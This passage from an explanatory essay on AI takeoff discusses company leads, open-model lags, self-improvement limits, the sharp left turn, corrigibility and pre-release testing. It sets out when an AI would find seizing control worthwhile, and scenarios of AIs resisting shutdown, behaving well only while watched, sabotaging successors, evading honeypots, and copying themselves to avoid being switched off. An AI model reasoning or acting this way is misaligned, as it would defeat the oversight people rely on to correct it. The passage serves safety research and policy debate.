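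A takeover would also be harder in the industry Hanson expected, where companies trade AI components, because a leading company's suppliers and rivals would improve along with it. A company could try to keep its best ideas secret, but it would give up the income from selling them, and competitors that traded with one another might overtake it. It would also have to make anything that others refused to sell it.

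### The same gain with a different lead

If other people also have AI, we can't judge much from the size of a gain until we know how long they need to match it. If a company suddenly becomes able to do ten months of work every month while its rivals continue at the old pace, its lead grows by nine months of work each month until they match its speed.

| Time until rivals catch up | Work the leader does by then | Extra work compared with its rivals |
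|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 20 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 4 months | 3.3 years | 3 years |
| 7 months | 5.8 years | 5.3 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 18 years |

The gain is tenfold in every row. With a two-year lead, the company gets 18 extra years of work, which might be enough to develop weapons that nobody else understands. A two-week lead gives it about four extra months, and gaps of that size are already common between competitors in many industries.

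This comparison leaves out two things that could change the result. Factories and experiments take time however fast anyone thinks, so the company may not be able to use much of the extra work before its lead ends. But an attack on computer systems might take only days, and the leader could use it to stop its rivals from catching up, so even a two-week lead is unsafe if the leader can do something decisive in that time.

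A lead of a given length may also give a larger advantage when progress is faster. If capability triples every year, a company four months ahead has about 1.4 times the capability of its rivals. If everyone's progress becomes ten times as fast and the lead stays at four months, the company has about 39 times their capability.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) considered it plausible that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology had been enough to overpower rivals. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

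But he later found a mistake in his argument that a leader could keep such a lead. If most of the leader's acceleration comes from public ideas, its rivals accelerate too, and the gap in time shrinks. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas its rivals lack. At one new idea a day, the rivals need 100 days to catch up, but at ten a day they need only ten. By contrast, two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, even though the distance between them grows. To keep a four-month lead while everyone else speeds up tenfold, a company would have to produce its private advantages much faster than before.

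Whether the size or the duration of a lead matters more depends partly on the conflict. In a battle, the size of the technological gap at that moment matters most. A plan that requires building factories in secret needs months in which nobody else can interfere, so a huge technical advantage that lasts a week may not help much.

### How quickly others catch up

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, give some idea of how long an AI company can stay ahead. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its general index. It had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

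How far open models lag behind the leading models varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind in hacking. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the same institute and a US government body, found that Kimi K3, an open model released that July, was significantly worse at hacking than the newest leading models.

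If rivals lagged by four to seven months, a company that suddenly began working ten times faster would gain three to five extra years of work before they caught up. A two-week lag would give it far less, and a two-year lag far more. The lag between competing companies with closed models is usually shorter than four to seven months, and no model since GPT-4 has led Epoch's index for much more than three months.

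These figures could be too low, because the gap appears to be larger on private tests, which developers can't prepare for. They also cover only publicly available models, and a company may use a better model internally for months before releasing it. Even a rival that matches the best model needs enough hardware to run as many copies.

The gap in ability has so far averaged 8 points on Epoch's index, nearly twice the initial step that came with reasoning models, and nobody has come close to dominating the world with it. But progress was fairly regular over this period, and the lag after a one-off jump could be different. If the jump came from a simple idea, one departing employee could take it to a rival, but catching up might take much longer than seven months if it needed a huge cluster or years of unpublished work.

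A short lag makes it harder for any one AI to dominate, but it also means that more AIs have dangerous skills. Sotala describes a world of many AIs, each facing the risk that a stronger one will act first. Some attack early, despite little chance of success, because they expect their chances to get worse, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Rivals that keep pace with one another could therefore prevent a decisive strategic advantage while making major strategic advantages more common.

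## Which friendly-AI arguments still hold if self-improvement stops early?

Most arguments for friendly AI hold just as well if self-improvement soon hits a ceiling. The commenter who argued for the one-jump view in 2010 said this of the arguments in general, but some require a large gain in capability, and one of the field's main research problems came from the expectation that an AI would rewrite itself many times.

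| Argument | What it requires | If self-improvement stops after a round or two |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals | Neither a jump nor a loop | Unaffected |
| Many goals favour staying switched on and gaining resources | Neither, but the AI must be able to plan | Unaffected, though a weaker AI has less to gain from a power grab |
| Safety measures that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones | One large gain | Holds if the gain is large |
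| There may be no second try | One gain that takes an AI beyond human control | Holds if the ceiling is above that level |
| Goals must survive many rewrites | Repeated self-modification | Mostly lapses, though any remaining rewrite can still go wrong |

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A chess program can get better at winning without acquiring the goal of making the game enjoyable for its opponent, no matter how it got better. Instrumental convergence is the claim that AIs with different goals would benefit from many of the same things, such as resources. An AI built to cure a disease and an AI built to calculate digits of pi would both make more progress with more computers, and neither could continue if someone switched it off.

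The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, did much of the early work on friendly AI. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) makes a case for caution that doesn't depend on repeated self-improvement. People control their surroundings with tools and strategies that their intelligence let them develop. A system smarter than the best human brains in practically every field could probably develop its own, whether it came from one training run or from rewriting itself many times.

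An early stop does affect whether an AI would act on these incentives. Suppose an AI can achieve 20% of what it wants by doing its job, all of it by seizing control, and nothing if it tries to seize control and fails. Trying is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20%. If the AI stops improving slightly above human level and has a 5% chance of success, it does better by doing its job. If it stops far above human level and has a 90% chance, it does better by trying to seize control, although its goals are the same. The weaker AI might still try if it expected people to replace it soon. Its job might then achieve only 2% of what it wants, which is worth less than a 5% chance of achieving all of it.

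### Goals that survive a rewrite

Suppose an AI's goals have a 99% chance of staying intact each time it rewrites itself. The chance that they survive two rewrites is 98%, but it falls to 37% after 100 rewrites and about 0.004% after 1,000. For a 98% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites, each rewrite would need a 99.998% chance of keeping the goals intact. Ordinary testing is unlikely to show that a rewrite is that reliable. One researcher argued that even a human mind copied into a computer couldn't safely make a billion changes to itself without formal proofs for most of them.

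In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which can then approve others, like a repeating pattern of tiles. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 obstructs the simplest version of this approach.

Imagine an agent that acts only when it can prove, in a logical system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule. The parent can't predict everything the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will first prove each action safe in T. To approve the successor, it therefore has to prove this about each action the successor might take:

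If T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.

The parent already relies on T, but by Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves this action is safe, then it is safe" only if T can also prove outright that the action is safe. The parent would therefore have to check every action itself, which would leave little point in building a cleverer successor.

A reader of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a less technical account of the tiling agents paper, suggested that a parent agent only needs to check that its successor follows the same rule, but wondered whether this would stop the agents from improving their logic. This check also leaves the parent unable to prove that following the rule leads to safe actions, which is what it needed to establish.

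Another way to avoid the problem is for the parent to use a stronger logic than its successor. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁. An agent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀, but then no levels are left. Starting with more levels allows more successors, but only a finite number. In this model, that limit is a serious problem for an AI that is supposed to improve itself indefinitely, but one that stops after two rounds avoids most of the difficulty.

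Most AI systems don't prove that their actions are safe, and any realistic agent would have to deal with uncertainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would keep their goals, though. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, meaning they choose the action with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. These agents are idealised, so the results don't show whether a neural network would keep its goals when retrained.

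A single rewrite can still change a system's goals. If it replaces most of the design, the chance of preserving those goals might be 70% instead of 99%, and after two such rewrites it would be only 49%. But people can examine two successors far more carefully than a thousand, and they can keep the original for comparison.

One round of self-improvement is also enough for sabotage. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the AI systems that come after it. A theorem about how an agent can trust its successor wouldn't help, because the problem is whether people can trust the agent itself.

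Alex Mennen suggested that the difficulty of keeping goals stable could also be one reason self-improvement stops early, because an AI might decide not to build a successor it can't trust.

### Was the loop essential to the older case?

In a 2021 conversation, Richard Ngo criticised Yudkowsky for spending so much time on recursive self-improvement. Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, and his colleague Rob Bensinger defended Yudkowsky in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022). Soares outlined the essay, and Bensinger wrote most of it up.

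Soares and Bensinger defend the argument from recursive self-improvement as a reply to the views of its time. Around 2008, most people who discussed the subject thought that AI could never greatly exceed people, or that economic growth would continue at its usual pace even if it did. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing on trend even after AI began to contribute to research. Recursive self-improvement was a simple reason to think these views were wrong. According to Soares and Bensinger, the argument's important conclusion was that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly leave people far behind, not "expect seed AI".

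Soares accepts that seed AI was probably Yudkowsky's best guess before deep learning took off. In 2003 no approach to AI worked very well, so it was reasonable to think that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Anyone who understood it could write a small, clean program and let it improve itself. Instead, people found ways to get a lot of intelligence out of huge neural networks without understanding it much better. Soares now thinks the first general AI might be so messy inside that it could invent a devastating technology before it could work out how to improve itself.

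A commenter called this history misleading, because the Singularity Institute had planned to build a seed AI. The commenter cited the institute's website from about 2006 and a 2011 debate in which Yudkowsky jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions".

The commenter seems right about the institute's plans, and Soares seems right that the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Self-improvement mattered more to the choice of research than to the case for worrying about AI. An AI can far surpass people without being a seed AI, but an organisation that plans to build a program that rewrites itself has good reason to study whether the program's goals would survive, and much less reason to study how to control a large neural network that nobody understands.

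Christiano raised a similar challenge in the discussion under the essay. He thought self-improvement seemed to be a strong background assumption behind MIRI researchers' doubts about safety research on ordinary machine learning, not only a simple argument that AI would eventually surpass people. He found it strange to dismiss that research if they thought there was even a 50% chance that ordinary training would still drive progress at the crucial time.

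Christiano expects AI to become better than people at AI research at about the same time as it becomes better at other work. He also expects AI companies to share most improvements much as they do now. He predicted that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will already produce at least hundreds of billions of dollars in value a year outside AI research, and more likely about a trillion. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic suggests that this prediction will soon be testable, although nobody has a good measure of how much value AI produces.

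Soares replied that his doubts don't depend much on recursive self-improvement. He thinks evolution pushed humans past some threshold that chimpanzees never reached, after which human abilities grew rapidly by means other than evolution. Something similar could happen with AI, and an AI might reach this threshold before it could improve itself. He suspected that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes confused this threshold with the point at which an AI can improve itself, and he apologised.

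Another participant argued that an AI might gain many abilities together. Human brains have no separate parts for astronomy, biotechnology and economics, yet people developed all these sciences within a few centuries. An AI able to do one science might therefore be able to do them all, and the combined effect could be enormous even if no single ability's effect was. But people had much the same brains for hundreds of thousands of years before they had any science, so the example is weaker evidence that an AI would develop the sciences quickly once it had the ability.

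### Yudkowsky's revised view

In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that AI was generalising with much simpler designs than he had expected and improving quickly as developers used more computing power. He could now imagine a system reaching human level or somewhat beyond without recursive self-improvement or the other methods he had once thought necessary. In his words, "You could have fast capability gain well before anything like a FOOM started." He found it more plausible that AI might stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence, but he wasn't sure this would help.

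If a fast takeoff needs only one jump in capability, the older case for friendly AI is stronger, because it no longer depends on repeated self-improvement, a premise many people doubted. Expecting self-improvement to stop early would then not be a reason to expect slow progress. The idea that one jump is enough also fits what happened with reasoning models.

An early stop to self-improvement weakens the older friendly-AI case because AI could then pause at a useful level, which Yudkowsky had earlier thought unlikely. If AI stays useful but controllable for several years, people can study its failures and use it for safety research. An early stop also makes research on ordinary neural networks more valuable, as Christiano had argued, because the first dangerous system may well be a neural network of this kind.

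How useful such a pause would be depends on how capable AI is when the pause begins. Yudkowsky imagined systems somewhat above human level, and many copies of one such system might already be hard to control.

### The sharp left turn

The AI Alignment Forum's short reference entry *Sharp Left Turn* describes a scenario in which an AI's abilities spread to many new areas during training but its earlier safety properties do not. Soares makes this argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) and says he isn't talking about recursive self-improvement. He points out that people far outstrip other animals even though they can't rewrite their own minds. Self-improvement could cause a sharp left turn, but a single jump in general ability would be enough.

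His example is a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains an AI in many games and simulations. It trains the AI to let certain characters remove it from a game, so that it learns to accept being switched off. It also trains the AI to answer moral questions, and the AI does well at both. Then the AI's general ability jumps, and it gets much better at subjects far from anything in its training. It realises that it can't achieve its goals if someone switches it off, and the habit it learned in games is too shallow to stop it from acting on that.

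Soares expects an AI's abilities to generalize further than its safety because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think well. Arithmetic works for both apples and planets, so an AI that learns it in one place can use it everywhere. But what the AI wants is a "free parameter", because an AI can think accurately while pursuing almost any goal. An AI with a false belief about engineering will build machines that break, but one with a goal that people dislike may still do very well.

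He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and it gave them a desire for food and sex. For a long time those desires led to children. Then people became clever enough to invent contraception, which let them satisfy their desire for sex without having children.

Pope, who thinks human evolution is a poor guide to AI training, also objects to this use of it. In the comparison he criticises in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, ordinary training corresponds to evolution, and some process inside the AI corresponds to human learning and gains abilities much faster than training could add them. He rejects the comparison because developers, unlike evolution, already keep what a learner has learned.

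Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thinks Pope goes too far, because if understanding an event's cause ruled out comparisons with it, we would have to throw out most comparisons. That is a fair point, but we can use the cause to predict where a comparison is likely to fail, and AI training differs from evolution in the respect that Pope describes.

Steven Byrnes thinks that Pope has explained only part of the human advantage. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that progress requires people to come up with ideas, share them, judge which are good, and keep building on those. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. Byrnes thought that the AI models publicly available at the time had little ability to make this kind of progress without people, but he warned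 that this could change quickly. An AI that could do so in every field might go far beyond what people know.

Pope replies that an AI can teach itself only where it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them, because it can then generate many answers and learn from the best. Byrnes thinks this leaves out how judgement improves, since people who spend years on mathematics get better at telling which ideas are promising, even if nobody checks their work. If he is right, AI could make rapid progress even in fields where answers are hard to score.

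An AI's behaviour could change without any self-modification if it changes its surroundings, so solving the problem of goal stability would not be enough. Byrnes illustrates this with a story about Ev, a fictional designer who made human beings 100,000 years ago. Ev wanted them to leave many descendants, so she gave them a liking for sweet food, an aversion to pain and other drives, and checked that these worked well in Africa at the time. She returns today to find ice cream, contraception and video games. Nobody has rewritten people's brains, and they still have the same drives, but they have changed their surroundings so much that those drives now have results Ev never expected.

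Critics of the sharp left turn hypothesis argue that an AI's safety might generalize further than its abilities. It is usually easier to know what you want than to know how to get it. Most people don't know how to make a deadly new virus, but they know they don't want anyone to make one. An AI that had learned what people want could apply that knowledge to things nobody yet knows how to do, and could ask when it wasn't sure.

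One reader of Byrnes's review added that developers can describe what they want in far more detail than Ev could. A language model learns from court judgments, philosophy books and millions of stories about how people felt when something happened to them. A capable AI will therefore probably understand human wishes well, but Soares would reply that it could understand them without sharing them, just as people now understand natural selection and still use contraception.

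Both sides have a point, and it is hard to test which is right about systems that don't exist yet. Soares doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against his view, because he would expect an AI to give them before a sharp left turn too. He admits that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because he doesn't expect much more warning. That may be true, but it makes his argument hard to check. But the argument depends on only one large jump in capability, so evidence that self-improvement will stop early doesn't count against it.

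### Time to learn from failures

The most important objection to the "no second try" argument is that people usually make technology safe by using it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. In a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book warning about superintelligence, one critic argued that this will work for AI too unless there is an intelligence explosion. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, and developers learned to avoid this in later models. The critic expects people to release many imperfect systems, each a little more capable than the last, without any single system suddenly taking over the world.

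Others in the discussion replied that people still get only one chance with the first AI that could take control if its goals were wrong. People can learn a lot from weaker systems before then, but a weak system's failure to take over does not fully test a strong one. The critic answered that there may never be a moment when one AI could take control, because control would pass to AI gradually.

The one-jump view falls between these positions, with neither an explosion nor a steady series of small steps. Suppose AI becomes 32 times as capable over several years. If each new system is twice as capable as the last, this takes five new systems, and people can learn from the first four before the fifth arrives. If one system makes the whole jump, there are no intermediate systems to learn from. Even if AI then stays at the same level for ten years, people gain experience only with the most capable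 system, not with the four that would have prepared them for it. Ord similarly warns that self-improvement could make the jumps between releases so large that society has no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

A plateau is still valuable if the system is too weak to escape human control, because it gives people time to find faults they missed at first. What they learn stays relevant, since next year's system will be much like the one they studied. With steady rapid progress, developers may replace a system before anyone understands how it fails.

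If the AI is strong enough to escape control, a plateau may help it more than it helps people. The AI could use the time to earn money, copy itself to other computers and make itself hard to switch off, perhaps without needing to improve any further.

A jump in ability may also produce a smaller jump in results, which would leave more time to respond. One commenter on Pope's essay compared a person and an AI designing an experiment. The person takes a week and has a 50% chance of success, while the AI takes an hour and has a 75% chance. If the experiment takes three weeks to run, the person needs 28 days in total and the AI about 21. The AI's chance of success per day is therefore only about twice the person's, although it designs the experiment far faster. This argument is weaker for tasks that don't require slow experiments, such as persuading people or attacking computer networks.

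### When would an AI accept correction?

Time is useful only if people notice that the system has failed and can correct it. An engineer who doubted a fast takeoff argued that almost nothing works at first, so an AI that tried to improve itself would keep breaking down and need a person to fix it. When someone replied that another copy of the AI could do the fixing, the engineer compared this to asking a patient with severe delusions to treat someone with the same delusions.

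The engineer's argument is persuasive about systems that don't work, but an AI with the wrong goals might work very well. If it behaves well because it knows people are watching, its fault won't draw attention the way a crash does, and experience with programs that crash won't necessarily help people find it.

People also need to be able to act on a fault once they have found it. That is much easier if the AI runs in a few data centres that its developer controls than if anyone can download it. It is harder if people rely heavily on the AI. A hospital that can't run without an AI system may keep using it even when staff know it has a dangerous fault.

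Finally, the AI must not successfully resist correction. It might be too weak to do so, or it might expect to gain more by cooperating, as in the example where a takeover is worthwhile only if it has at least a 20% chance of success. The safest case is an AI that accepts correction whether or not it could win, a property researchers call corrigibility.

Yudkowsky illustrates how hard this may be with the task of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then doing nothing else. An AI needs great ability to make the strawberries. If it makes them instead of something else, its developers have given it the goal they intended. If it then stops, they have probably also limited what it does, because most goals give an AI a reason to carry on, if only to protect the plate. Soares thinks training an AI to accept being switched off will tend to fail when its ability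 increases suddenly, since almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running.

Supervision could make a large difference. Ev left people alone for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch an AI as it works, check samples of its decisions and sometimes examine what is happening inside it. Byrnes accepts that this difference is important, but he doubts that people will stay involved in every step, because an AI that has to wait for human approval is slower and less useful. He also thinks that obedient AI is not enough for a good future, since people sometimes ask for dangerous things. He gives the example of governments that fund research on dangerous viruses despite the risk of a laboratory escape.

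If an AI's capability jumps once and then plateaus, its developers will have time to correct it only if it remains too weak to stop them or if they made it corrigible before the jump. They can't count on having time to make it corrigible afterwards.

### Testing before each large step

If the jump itself is the main danger, the most useful safety work comes before it. A developer could split a large step into smaller ones, for example by trying a new training method on a small model before the full-sized one, and test each version before going further. This would recreate some of the intermediate systems that a single jump would skip. It would not work if the new ability appeared only in the largest version.

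The engineer who doubted a fast takeoff suggested testing AI in simulated environments that contain honeypots, which are tempting chances to misbehave, such as a password left where the AI can find it. This can reveal bad behaviour before an AI has any real power. However, a capable AI might recognise the trap. Byrnes also doubts that tests before release could ever give high confidence about an AI that keeps learning, because it will later have options that the test designers didn't think of, just as Ev could not have tested people's response to video games.

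Ord lists possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement, including limits on how much capability can increase in a month, compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and bans on some approaches. These could come from laws, industry standards or a company's own policies. He also suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

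A monthly limit would have to apply to the release or use of a system, because developers may not know how capable it is until they have trained it. Suppose the limit were two points a month on Epoch's index. The initial step from reasoning models was 4.7 points, so a developer would have had to spread its release over more than two months. But the uncertainty range for GPT-4's score was more than nine points wide, so regulators would struggle to tell whether a company had broken the limit.

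Reports of generation times would be more useful for detecting a self-improvement loop than for predicting a single jump in capability. If a company's generation time fell from six months to two, outsiders would learn that its loop was speeding up. But a company could report six months every time and still produce a system far more capable than the last. Reporting how much each generation improved would also help.

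Compulsory pauses fit the one-jump view best, because they don't depend on how many rounds of improvement led to a given level of capability. To be useful, a pause has to begin before the developer gives the new system access to the internet, other companies' computers or its own training code, and last long enough for people outside the company to test the system.
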